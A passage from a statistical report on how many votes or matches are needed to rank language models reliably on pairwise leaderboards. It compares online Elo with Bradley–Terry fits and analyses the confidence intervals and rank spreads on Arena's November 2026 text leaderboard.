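An influence that all votes share does more damage. If every pair of votes has correlation ρ, any number of votes is worth less than 1/ρ independent ones. In Lee's example, detecting a margin of 0.05 takes 1,051 independent votes. With a correlation of 0.0001, it takes 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number of votes is enough, because they are always worth fewer than 1,000 independent ones.

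### Direct matches and common opponents

On a large leaderboard any two models seldom meet, and their ratings rest mainly on matches against others. This indirect route takes more matches.

Suppose A and B each play n matches against the same opponents, all of about their own strength. Each model's share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The shares are independent, so their variances add, and the difference between them has a standard error of √2 × 0.5/√n. The difference to detect is still about δ, because a lead of d points puts A's share about that far above B's. Since the standard error is √2 times as large, each model needs twice as many matches, or about (1,592/d)².

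When two models play third opponents instead of each other, detecting a 10-point lead takes about 25,300 matches per model, up from 12,700. The total is about 50,700, four times the number of direct matches needed, because a match against a third opponent provides evidence about only one of the two models.

Medical researchers have the same problem when two drugs have each been tested against a placebo but never against each other. Thorlund and Mills (2012), in *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis*, calculate that such trials need 4,000 patients to match the precision of a head-to-head comparison with 1,000. For unequal numbers, the indirect evidence is worth

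n_A × n_B / (n_A + n_B)

direct observations. A new model with 1,000 matches and an established one with 10,000 therefore have the equivalent of 909 direct matches, enough to reveal a lead of about 37 points. Further matches for the established model could never raise the equivalent above 1,000.

*Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons* states that the factor of four assumes equal variances and equal numbers. In model rankings, badly matched opponents make the variances unequal. The information a match gives about a rating is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the model's probability of winning, and is greatest at p = 0.5. Against opponents 400 points weaker, a model wins 91% of its matches and needs about three times as many matches as it would against equal opponents to reach the same precision.

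Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested this on automated benchmarks, where an AI judge compares every model's answers with those of one fixed opponent, the anchor. They tried 22 anchors on 750 prompts. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat all the other models on about 500 of the prompts, so those results gave no information about how the others ranked. The ranking with o3 as anchor had a correlation of 0.818 with the ranking from comparing every pair of models. With Gemma 3 27B, a model of middling strength, the correlation was 0.957. Even with the most informative anchor, about 39% of the comparisons did not help show which of two models was better. At that rate, a one-sided test with 80% power would need about 1,012 prompts to detect a 55–45 split, more than the 750 available.

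Indirect evidence does have a large advantage, because each match counts towards many comparisons. In an all-play-all of M closely matched models analysed with a Bradley–Terry fit, each model must play 2(M−1)/M times as many matches as a direct comparison of two models would need for the same precision. The factor is 1 for two models, 1.8 for ten and almost 2 for forty. Ten models thus need about 114,000 matches in total to give every pair the precision of 12,700 direct matches, compared with 571,000 if the 45 pairs were tested separately. The saving depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption that all the results can be predicted from one number per model.

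### From one pair to a whole field

When several models are ranked, most of the matches are needed to separate those with the closest ratings. Suppose four models have true ratings of 1,500, 1,400, 1,395 and 1,300. Direct tests of the three neighbouring pairs take about 130, 50,700 and 150 matches, so the middle pair accounts for more than 99% of the total. Adding models usually increases the number of matches needed because it narrows the gaps between neighbours. Five models spread evenly over 400 points are 100 points apart, but 41 models over the same range are 10 points apart, and each neighbouring pair needs about a hundred times as many matches.

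Some researchers use simulation to estimate how many matches are needed to rank a whole set of models. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) defines power as the probability of recovering the ranking of 24 transcription systems. With each participant making 30 comparisons, the estimated power was 87% for 60 participants and 92% for 80. Eighty participants make 2,400 comparisons, or at most 200 per system, which could reliably separate adjacent systems only if they were more than 100 Elo points apart. The result therefore depends heavily on the gaps the simulation assumed between systems and on how exactly the ranking had to be recovered.

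Testing many pairs also produces more false positives. Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally strong and each pair were tested at the 5% level on its own matches, 2.25 pairs would wrongly appear different on average, and about nine tournaments in ten would have at least one such pair.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each of the 45 pairs then has to pass a test at the 0.11% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. A's share of wins must now lie 3.26 standard errors from one half instead of 1.96. With 90% power for each pair, the constant in the formula rises from 2.63 to about 5.2, or to about 7.0 for the 780 pairs among 40 models. Detecting a 10-point lead then takes about 24,900 direct matches with ten models and 33,700 with forty. The correction adds far fewer matches than a closer rival would,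 since 17 times as many pairs raise the number needed by only about a third.

Published comparisons on fixed tests show effects of similar size. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares 37 models, which make 666 pairs, with 100 observations for each. Correcting for all the pairs raises the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations, and getting back to 0.28 would take almost three times as many observations. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of how well systems route requests in twelve languages, 55 of 78 pairs differed at the 1% level before correction and 48 after it.

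A list of ranks needs a correction for multiple comparisons even if nobody tests the pairs one by one, because each rank depends on all the scores. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged this when they built Arena's ranking, but they also published uncorrected intervals because the corrected ones were more conservative. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) derives ranges of ranks much like Arena's rank spread, but from corrected pairwise comparisons. If all the pairwise intervals contain the true differences, every model's range contains its true rank.

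### The top group or the full order

Finding the top group often takes fewer matches than finding the full order, because only the gap between the last model in the group and the first one outside it matters. In the field of four, the best model leads by 100 points, so it is easy to identify. Identifying the top two takes as many matches as finding the full order, because second and third place are only 5 points apart. Identifying the top three again takes few matches.

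Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, proved a general result of this kind. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the organisers choose at random which pairs meet, and that the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest stays below a fixed limit. They measure the gap at the edge of the group as

Δ_K = (s_K − s_(K+1)) / s_max,

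the difference in strength between the models ranked K and K+1, divided by the greatest strength in the field. To identify exactly the top K of M models, it is enough to play a total number of matches proportional to

M log M / Δ_K².

A standard Bradley–Terry fit with a small adjustment achieves this. *Spectral MLE* (2015) had already shown that no method can reduce the number of matches needed to guarantee success by more than a constant factor.

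As with a single pair, halving the gap quadruples the number of matches. For a fixed gap, going from 20 models to 40 multiplies the total by about 2.5. The total more than doubles because of the logarithm, which reflects that in a larger field, at least one model is more likely to cross the boundary by chance.

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, obtained the same dependence without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. They rank models by number of wins and define the gap as the difference between two models' average win probabilities against the field. They also show that recovering the full order requires every pair of neighbours to be as far apart as the lowest model in a top group and the next one down must be to identify that group. The smallest gap between neighbours therefore determines the number of matches needed for the full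 order.

These theorems describe how the required number of matches grows, but they are of little use for deciding how many to run. Shah and Wainwright prove that counting wins succeeds above one gap size and that every method can fail below another, but the first gap is 56 times the second, which translates to a factor of about 3,100 in the number of matches. The formula for a pair of models, corrected for the number of tests, gives a much more useful figure for an actual tournament.

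The single best model is often harder to identify than a larger top group, because the leaders tend to be close. *FlavourBench* (2026), a cooking benchmark of 534 tasks, recalculated its ranking 5,000 times, using about half of the tasks each time. The overall order hardly changed (the median correlation with the full ranking was 0.952), and typically four of the top five models stayed in the top five. But the leader kept first place only 46.1% of the time.

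### When the test finds no difference

A non-significant result means that the matches were too few to rule out equality, not that the models are equal. In the 321 votes on GPT-4 and Claude-v1, GPT-4 won 55% of about 215 decisive votes. If 55% is its true win probability, a test with that many decisive votes would detect the difference only about a third of the time, and detecting it 90% of the time would take about 960. Lee argues that testers should call such comparisons underpowered. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls two models "statistically unresolved" when the confidence interval for their difference includes zero.

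Small contests also distort the results that reach significance. With 100 matches, a model needs at least 60 wins to pass the test, which corresponds to a lead of 70 Elo points. If its true lead is 20 points, it passes about 9% of the time, and each time the observed lead is at least three and a half times the true lead. The weaker model passes in another 0.7% of contests, so about one significant result in 15 puts the weaker model ahead.

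Showing that two models are practically equal requires a different test. The tester must choose a lead too small to matter and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit on both sides. If the limit is 10 points and the models are exactly equal, a 95% interval has a 90% chance of fitting within it after about 15,700 matches, somewhat more than it takes to detect a 10-point lead. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) applies a related idea to ranks by ignoring differences in accuracy of less than two percentage points. With that allowance, models' ranges of ranks that had been clearly separate overlapped.

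## How much chance error Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings carry

The match counts in the previous section assume that every match has equal weight. A Bradley–Terry fit weights matches equally, so its chance error keeps shrinking as matches accumulate. Online Elo gives recent matches more weight than old ones, so beyond a certain point, more matches don't make its ratings more precise.

### The lasting noise in online Elo

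After a match between A and B, online Elo replaces A's rating R_A with

R_A + K(S − E).

S is A's score in the match (1, ½ or 0), and E is A's win probability, calculated from the two ratings before the match. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Suppose A's strength is constant and A plays only opponents of about its own level, whose ratings are correct and stay fixed. Near a win probability of one half, the slope of the Elo curve is ln(10)/1,600, so each rating point changes the expected win probability by about 1/695. If A is overrated by x points, it scores on average x/695 less per match than its rating predicts, which lowers its rating by an average of about Kx/695 points per match. But each result is close to a coin toss, which has a standard deviation of 0.5, so luck moves the rating up or down by about K/2 points per match.

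If V is the variance of the rating error before a match, the variance afterwards is

V(1 − K/695)² + K²/4.

The noise stops changing when this equals V. Ignoring a very small term, that happens at V = 695K/8, or about 87K, and the standard deviation is

√(87K) ≈ 9.3√K.

An Elo rating eventually fluctuates around its true value with a standard deviation of about 19 points when K = 4 and about 53 points when K = 32. This standard deviation does not depend on the number of matches, so the rating is as noisy after a million matches as after a thousand.

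Chance error in Elo ratings persists as matches accumulate because older results lose influence. Each new match multiplies the influence of all earlier ones by 1 − K/695. With K = 4, the latest 120 matches carry half the total weight, and with K = 32, the latest 15 do.

Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, gives the same formula and tests it on a simulated league of 30 players, repeated 200 times. With an average K of 20, the predicted and simulated standard deviations were both 42 points. With K = 60, the predicted value was 72 and the simulated value was 76.

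A smaller K reduces the noise but makes a new rating settle more slowly. A starting error takes about 695/K matches to shrink to 37% of its size, and Szczecinski treats a rating as settled after two to three times that many matches. That means 350 to 520 matches for K = 4 and 43 to 65 for K = 32. National football teams play so few matches that most had not reached this point after six years of FIFA's Elo-based ranking.

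One model's lead over another is noisier than either rating, because both ratings fluctuate by chance. The lead's standard deviation is about 13√K, or 26 points for K = 4 and 75 for K = 32. Szczecinski suggests requiring a lead at least this large before calling one player stronger, which gives about an 84% chance of being right. On the world chess federation's March 2026 list, neighbouring players in the top 20 were less than 20 points apart, too close to separate by this rule at any K the federation uses.

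Noisy ratings also exaggerate leads, because a model rated far above its rivals has probably been lucky as well as good. In Szczecinski's simulated league, the Elo formula predicted results well only after leads were reduced by about 10% at K = 20 and 30% at K = 60. At K = 60, a 100-point lead therefore meant a win probability of about 60%, rather than the 64% the formula gives for the full lead.

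Cortez and Tossounian (2024), in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems*, proved that Elo ratings settle into a permanent pattern of fluctuation, whatever their starting values, and that for small K the typical error is at most of order √K. The long-run average of a rating also differs slightly from the true strength. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) shows that this bias exists even with only two players. For two models whose true strengths are 200 points apart and K = 32, the bias widens the average gap between their ratings by roughly 8 points, which is small compared with the gap's standard deviation of 75.

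### The same results in another order

Elo gives recent matches more weight, so the final ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 with K = 32, and A wins four of seven matches against B. The table shows how A's lead changes when A's wins come first and when they come last.

| Match | Winner, A's wins first | A's lead | Winner, A's wins last | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
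| 1 | A | 32 | B | −32 |
| 2 | A | 61 | B | −61 |
| 3 | A | 87 | B | −87 |
| 4 | A | 112 | A | −48 |
| 5 | B | 70 | A | −11 |
| 6 | B | 31 | A | 22 |
| 7 | B | −4 | A | 52 |

A wins the series 4–3 in both orders, but finishes 4 points behind in the first and 52 points ahead in the second. This can make sense for chess players, because someone who has won the last four games may have improved. But if a language model has not changed between matches, their order contains no information about its strength. A Bradley–Terry fit gives A a lead of 50 points in both cases, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 3.

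### What studies of reordered results found

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how match order affects language models' Elo ratings. They simulated 1,000 matches between two models, with the better one winning 51%, 55% or 60% of the time, and recalculated the ratings with the same results in up to 10,000 different orders. They also varied K from 1 to 64. At a 60% win rate, one order was enough to show clearly which model was stronger. Near 50%, a single order often put the wrong model ahead, and a larger K made this worse. The average rating became stable at about 100 orders, so they recommended averaging over at least that many.

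The same pattern appeared in human votes on 400 prompts. When one model won 64% of the votes, the choice of K and the order of the matches made little difference. When two models split the votes 51 to 49, the ranking was volatile with one order but stable when ratings were averaged over 100 orders with a fairly small K.

A very small K caused a different problem. In simulations with three models, K = 1 gave the wrong ranking in two of four scenarios, even after averaging over 100 match orders, while K = 16 gave the right ranking in all four. This is probably because a rating with K = 1 needs at least 1,400 matches to settle, and some of these models had played only 1,000, so their ratings were still moving away from the starting value.

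Averaging ratings over many match orders removes the noise from the ordering, but not the luck in the results. A model that wins 51% of matches in the long run fails to win a majority of 1,000 matches about a quarter of the time, and reordering those matches doesn't change how many it won. The error margins in *Elo Uncovered* can therefore be misleading. *Elo Uncovered* reports one rating as 1528.50 ± 0.35, but the 0.35 measures only how precisely 100 orders determine the average over all orders. The chance error from using only 1,000 matches is more than 10 points.

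Later studies used real votes from Arena. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Unraveled*, compared four rating methods on 244,978 votes between 57 models and tried 100 values of each adjustable setting. Online Elo was the most sensitive to its setting, K. The Bradley–Terry ranking correctly ordered 77% of the sets of three models in which A had beaten both B and C, and B had beaten C, compared with 68% for online Elo.

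Online Elo was nevertheless better at predicting the winners of votes the researchers had held back, scoring 0.90 against 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Daynauth and colleagues attribute the difference to the uneven pairing of models on Arena. On a smaller set of 2,858 matches, where all models had played about equally often, the two methods scored the same. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) also found that online Elo often predicts well, even where one strength per competitor does not fully describe the results. But a method can predict well across a whole field and still put close competitors in the wrong order, because almost any prediction for a near-even match is right about half the time.

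The two methods differ mainly in how they order such neighbours. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) shuffled 4,321 Arena votes on 20 models 1,000 times and averaged the resulting Elo ratings, which put Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B. A Bradley–Terry fit reversed that order. Liu and colleagues argue that the fit is right, because Koala-13B had collected many wins against weak models. But each model had only about 430 votes, enough to reliably detect only leads of about 77 points or more, so the votes cannot show which of the two was stronger.

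In Ajayi and Mitra's *HumorRank* (2026), AI judges compared jokes by nine models in 10,800 matches. When the matches were processed in ten random orders with a K of 32, the final Elo ratings varied with a standard deviation of 29.5 points on average and 37.5 at most. That is less than the formula's 53 points, perhaps because the paper describes 32 as a maximum and typical steps may have been smaller. Ajayi and Mitra call the effect small because the models spanned more than 200 points, but it is large compared with the gaps in the middle of their table. The Elo ratings from one judge, even when averaged over the ten orders, put Gemini 2.5 Pro 6 points above Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the Bradley–Terry fit to the same matches put it 4 points below.

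Ajayi and Mitra use the Bradley–Terry fit for their main ranking and Elo only as a check, but some new evaluation systems still depend on averaged Elo. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) follows the advice of Boubdir and colleagues and recommends treating gaps under 50 points as practical ties.

### Fitting all matches at once

A Bradley–Terry fit maximises the likelihood, the probability of all the results together, which is the product of the probabilities of the single results. Computers usually work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over matches:

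log L = Σ [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)].

Here p is the win probability that the ratings imply for a match, and S is the actual score. Shuffling the matches has no effect because a sum is the same in any order.

At the best-fitting ratings, each model's actual number of wins equals the number the ratings predict, as long as all matches have equal weight. If a model had won more than predicted, raising its rating would make the results more probable. Online Elo applies the same principle one match at a time, as Liu and colleagues and Szczecinski both point out. After each match, it moves the two models' ratings a small step in the direction that makes that result more probable. K, which scales the steps, never shrinks, so the ratings keep moving however many matches are played.

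The log-likelihood has a single peak if one rating is fixed and the results connect all the models. A model that has won every match is an exception, because raising its rating always improves the fit. LMArena's *extended arena*, a post on variants of the Bradley–Terry model, keeps such ratings finite by penalizing extreme values.

The chance error of a fitted rating follows from the standard error of a share of wins. After n matches against well-matched opponents of known strength, that standard error is 0.5/√n. One rating point is worth 1/695 of a win, so the standard error of the rating is 695 × 0.5/√n, or about 347/√n points. The half-width of a 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times that, or about

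681/√n.

| Matches per model | Bradley–Terry fit | Online Elo, K = 4 | Online Elo, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±21.5 | ±36.5 | ±103 |
| 10,000 | ±6.8 | ±36.5 | ±103 |
| 100,000 | ±2.2 | ±36.5 | ±103 |

A Bradley–Terry interval of ±5 points takes about 18,500 matches. A settled online Elo rating is only as precise as a Bradley–Terry fit to 1,390/K matches, which is about 350 matches for K = 4 and 43 for K = 32.

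### What makes the intervals wider

The 681/√n rule applies when opponents are evenly matched, which is when the half-width is smallest. In general, the half-width is 340/√(n·p(1−p)), where p is the model's win probability. Against opponents 200 points weaker, it is 17% larger than in an even contest.

Although the opponents' ratings are also uncertain, the rule still gives about the right error for a model's rating relative to the average of the field in a large round-robin. The interval for one model's lead over another is wider, with a half-width of about 963/√n, because both ratings contain errors. If a platform fixes one model's rating as the reference point, that model's chance error goes into every other model's interval.

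For the same total number of votes, adding models leaves fewer votes per model and so increases the chance error in each rating. If 100,000 votes are spread evenly over 4 models, each model appears in 50,000 of them and the rule gives ±3.0 points. With 20 models, each appears in 10,000 and the rule gives ±6.8 points. Chiang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 4 to 20 models.

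When the fit corrects for uneven pairings, the intervals widen. Among twelve models in Chiang and colleagues' Arena data, the number of votes per pair ranged from 30 to 3,053. Suppose a model has 900 votes against one equal opponent and 100 against another, and the fit weights the votes so that the two pairings count equally. The 100 votes make up half of the result, and the 1,000 votes are as informative as 360 equally weighted ones. The interval widens from ±21.5 to ±36 points. The correction adds this chance error but makes the rating depend less on which opponents the model happened to face.

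Style adjustment also widens the interval around a rating. It adds terms to the fit for features such as an answer's length and formatting, so that a model does not gain rating points from these features alone. But if a model almost always writes longer answers than its opponents, the votes provide little evidence about whether people like the model or the length. The interval widens by a factor of roughly 1/√(1−R²), where R² measures how well the style differences predict whether the model appears in a match and on which side. An illustrative R² of 0.2 would make the interval 12% wider.

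### Bootstrap and sandwich intervals

Real leaderboards have unequal opponents and weights, so a computer has to calculate the confidence intervals. One method, the bootstrap, draws n votes at random from a file of n votes, putting each one back before the next draw, so some votes appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. It then fits the Bradley–Terry model to this sample and repeats the process many times. The range that contains the middle 95% of an AI model's fitted ratings is its 95% confidence interval.

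The bootstrap changes which votes enter the calculation, so it simulates the chance variation from collecting a different set of votes. Reordering the same votes would not change Bradley–Terry ratings.

The bootstrap also makes it easy to compare two models, because it shows how often one comes out ahead of the other. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by how efficiently their code runs, refits the Bradley–Terry model to 10,000 bootstrap samples to test which of 78 pairs of models differ. It then corrects for multiple comparisons with Holm's procedure, which is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. HumorRank used 200 samples, so only about five refits lie beyond each end of a 95% interval, which makes the ends imprecise.

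The sandwich formula gives an interval after a single fit. It needs two quantities. The first, H, is the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak. A sharp peak means that even a small change in the ratings would make the results much less probable. The second, G, measures how far the actual results scattered around the predicted ones. With many models, both are matrices, and the estimated variance is

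H⁻¹ G H⁻¹.

The name comes from G lying between two copies of H⁻¹. If results vary exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, G equals H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹, which gives the 681/√n rule for well-matched opponents.

Measuring the scatter gives a narrower interval than assuming coin tosses when some votes are ties. A tie between equal models scores ½, exactly as predicted, so it adds nothing to G. If 35% of votes are ties, the sandwich half-width is about 549/√n, compared with 681/√n from a formula that assumes coin tosses. The sandwich formula also accounts for the unequal weights that Arena gives to votes. It remains valid in large samples even when one strength per model does not describe the results perfectly. In that case, the interval is for the best-fitting strength, not any particular win probability.

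Chiang and colleagues tried both the bootstrap and the sandwich formula in simulations and chose the sandwich formula because its intervals were narrower in large samples. The intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, whatever the number of models. Neither method in its standard form accounts for repeated votes by one person. If the data identified voters, a bootstrap could do so by resampling each voter's votes together instead of drawing single votes.

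### Arena's change of method

Chiang and colleagues published Arena's first leaderboard in May 2023, with online Elo ratings based on about a week of votes. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) shows that the code used K = 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still gives K = 4 as Arena's setting, but Arena switched to a Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023, when it had more than 130,000 votes on over 40 models.

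Chiang and colleagues explained that the online Elo ratings varied too much. They had tried to find a K that kept the ratings stable but still let new models rise quickly, then calculated Elo scores for 1,000 random orders of the votes instead. This made the scores stable, but they also used the spread across those orders for their confidence intervals, which made the intervals too wide.

With K = 4, an Elo rating computed from a single order of the votes has a 95% range of about ±36.5 points, no matter how many votes the model has. The range for a Bradley–Terry rating narrows with more votes and is about ±681/√n points for n votes. In December 2023, that was about ±8 points for GPT-4 Turbo, which had 7,007 votes, and about ±21 for PPLX-7B-Online, which had 1,041. After Arena switched from Elo to Bradley–Terry, its intervals were correctly wider for new models with few votes.

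Arena also did not need an online method. Chess federations update ratings as results arrive from many places, and their players' strength changes. Arena has the whole history of votes in one place, and most of its models stay the same. The new method hardly changed the average scores or the ranking, so its main benefits were more precise ratings and more accurate intervals.

The fit assumes that each model's strength is constant, so Arena stopped combining different versions of a model under one name. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 then scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Part of that gap might have come from changes in Arena's users or in the available opponents, so Arena began collecting new votes on the March version. If a company changes a model without announcing it, the fit averages the old and new strengths, and its interval doesn't show that the model changed.

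Arena first calculated the new intervals with the bootstrap. Its open-source package Arena-Rank, which LMArena describes as the code behind all its leaderboards, now uses a direct formula. The package fits the Bradley–Terry model with or without style terms and can reweight votes to treat models with few matches fairly. It runs more than 30 times as fast as the old code, partly because it no longer refits the model for every bootstrap sample.

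Arena-Rank also prints the variance of each rating, which allows a better comparison of two models than checking whether their intervals overlap. In LMArena's example from July 2025, a March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 1097.9 (interval 1082.0 to 1113.8) and OpenAI's o3 is rated 1079.4 (1072.9 to 1085.9). The intervals overlap by about 4 points. The variances are 65.7 and 11.1, so if the two errors are roughly independent, the standard error of the difference is √(65.7 + 11.1), or 8.8 points. Gemini's lead is therefore 18.5 ± 17.2 points, a range that just excludes zero. The range would include zero after a correction for all the other pairs on the leaderboard.

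## What the votes on Arena's leaderboard can tell apart

Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text leaderboard of 22 November, using 9,241,799 votes. With so many votes, most scores have a small chance error, but the strongest models have very similar scores. The votes are therefore enough to establish only some parts of the order.

The table shows the ten highest scores one week earlier, for 9–15 November, when the board had 421 models. The rank spreads come from Arena, and the model names come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the board by a Chinese technology news site. "High" and "Max" are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

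| Rank | Model | Score and 95% interval | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
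| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |

### Is Carbon really ahead of Argon?

In the list for the following week, 16–22 November, IT之家 gave Carbon 1527 ± 10 and Argon 1520 ± 5. Dividing by 1.96 gives standard errors of 5.1 and 2.6 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

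√(5.1² + 2.6²) ≈ 5.7 points.

Carbon's lead is thus 7 ± 11 points, a range that runs from 4 points behind to 18 points ahead.

The same numbers can be used to estimate the probability that the order is right. If every possible lead was equally plausible before anyone voted (a flat prior), the true lead follows a bell curve centred on 7 with a standard deviation of 5.7. About 89% of that curve lies above zero, so Carbon is probably the stronger model, but there is about one chance in nine that Argon is. Because the published figures are rounded to whole numbers, the probability that Carbon is stronger could be anywhere from 84% to 93%.

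A week earlier the lead was 4 points, and the same calculation gave 76%. IT之家 called the two models joint first that week because the gap was within the margin of error. "Joint first" here means that the votes left the order uncertain, though 76% is still far from an even chance.

More votes on Argon would hardly help, because even if its score were known exactly, the error in Carbon's score would keep the probability below 92%. Argon gained about 6,400 votes during the week, while Carbon's count fell from 4,273 to 4,262, probably because Arena was no longer entering it in battles and its filters removed a few old votes. Carbon would need about 18,000 votes before the confidence interval for a 7-point lead excluded zero. In the list for 23–29 November, IT之家 gave both models the same scores as the week before.

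### Do the intervals match the number of votes?

The previous section estimated the half-width of a 95% interval as 681/√n points for a model with n votes against well-matched opponents. Ties should make the interval narrower. Arena also publishes a leaderboard that excludes ties, on which the top eight models have 23% to 26% fewer votes. If 24% of votes are ties, the half-width becomes 594/√n points.

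| Model | Votes | 681/√n | 594/√n | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4,273 | 10.4 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Muse Wonder | 12,696 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20,779 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45,469 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84,375 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3 |
| Google model in 21st place | 132,181 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 3 |

Both rules predict the published intervals well for models with few votes, but the intervals for models with many votes are wider than either rule predicts. The model ranked 21st has 132,181 votes, yet its interval is about as wide as the simple rule predicts for 50,000 votes.

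Every score seems to have an additional error of about 3 points that does not shrink as the model itself collects votes. Adding that error to the 594/√n rule (as a sum of squares) brings it within one point of all six published values. The error probably comes from the opponents' own uncertain ratings, the adjustment for style and the extra weight on rare pairings.

Some of this additional error may be shared by all models, for instance if it comes from the reference point of the scale. A shared error shifts all scores equally, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. The difference between two models with many votes may then be more certain than their separate intervals suggest. This matters little for Carbon and Argon, because most of the uncertainty comes from Carbon's small number of votes.

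### How Arena turns intervals into rank spreads

Arena sorts the models by score and gives each a unique rank. It also lists a rank spread, which is the range of ranks consistent with the confidence intervals. Carbon's interval in the first table runs from 1516 to 1536. No other model's interval is entirely above it, so Carbon's best rank is 1. Argon's interval reaches 1527 and Muse Wonder's reaches 1517, both above 1516, so these two models could rank above Carbon and its worst rank is 3.

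A model's best rank is the one it would have if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's were at the bottom. Its worst rank is for the reverse case. Both combinations are unlikely, so the ends of a spread are much less probable than its middle. Muse Wonder's spread starts at 1, for example, but on a flat prior the chance that it is stronger than Argon, let alone every other model, is only about 0.3%.

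### Overlapping intervals and false ties

Two models' intervals can overlap even when the votes clearly favour one model. If both intervals have half-width h, they overlap until the scores are 2h apart. But the 95% margin on the difference is √2 × h, or about 1.41h, because the two errors are unlikely to be extreme in opposite directions at once. For two models at ±5, a gap of 8 points is statistically significant, although their intervals overlap by 2 points. Requiring that equal-width intervals don't overlap is like testing the difference at the 0.6% level instead of the usual 5%.

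For example, the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 (1500–1506) and Muse Wonder (1505–1517) overlap slightly, but Muse Wonder's lead is 8 ± 6.7 points, a range that excludes zero.

Arena's own rule for ties is stricter still, since it treats two models as tied whenever their rank spreads overlap. Argon leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 21 ± 6.4 points, and their intervals are 12 points apart. Yet Argon's spread is 1–3 and Opus 4.7's is 3–14, so the two count as tied because both spreads include third place. The spreads overlap because Muse Wonder's interval is wide enough for it to rank above Argon or below Opus 4.7. Argon would be third if Carbon and Muse Wonder were both ahead of it, and Opus 4.7 would be third if only Carbon and Argon were ahead, but no single order puts both models third.

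Two models can also each be tied in this way with a third without being tied with each other. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 is tied with both Carbon and Muse Spark 1.3, but Carbon and Muse Spark 1.3 are not tied.

Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is too lax a test for someone who searches the whole board for differences. The 42 models from 10th to 51st place form 861 pairs. If all 42 were equally strong and had equally wide intervals, about five pairs would still have intervals that did not overlap. A buyer who compares two models chosen in advance can rely on the 95% margin for their difference, but someone who picks the most striking gap out of hundreds needs to correct for the number of pairs.

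### Why many votes do not fix a rank

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 24th in the week of 9–15 November, with a score of 1485 ± 10 from 3,995 votes and a rank spread of 9–50. The Google model in 21st place scored 1487 ± 3, with a spread of 13–31. It had 33 times as many votes as Kimi, but its spread still covered 19 places, compared with Kimi's 42.

The Google model's rank is uncertain mainly because many other models have similar scores. Even if its true score were known to be exactly 1487, its rank spread would still be about 13–26, because a dozen or so other models have intervals that include 1487. Only more votes in matches involving those models could narrow the spread much further.

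Scores fall from 1497 in 10th place to 1470 in 51st, an average of about 0.66 points per place. A lead of that size means a win probability of 50.1%. For two models with intervals of ±4, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores is 5.7 points, so the votes typically separate models in this part of the board only if they are at least about nine places apart.

Putting neighbouring models in order with 90% power takes (1,592/d)² votes per model, according to the earlier formula for models that mostly meet other opponents. With a gap of d = 0.66 points between neighbours, each model needs nearly six million votes. The Google model's 132,181 votes are about 2% of that. If the 42 models met only one another, so that each vote counted for two of them, they would need about 120 million votes altogether, 13 times as many as the whole board had on 22 November.

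The vote total on Arena's page rose by about 50,000 between 18 and 22 November. At that pace, collecting 120 million votes would take more than 25 years. Even then, neighbouring models separated by the average gap would have only a 90% chance of showing a significant difference, and closer pairs would need more votes.

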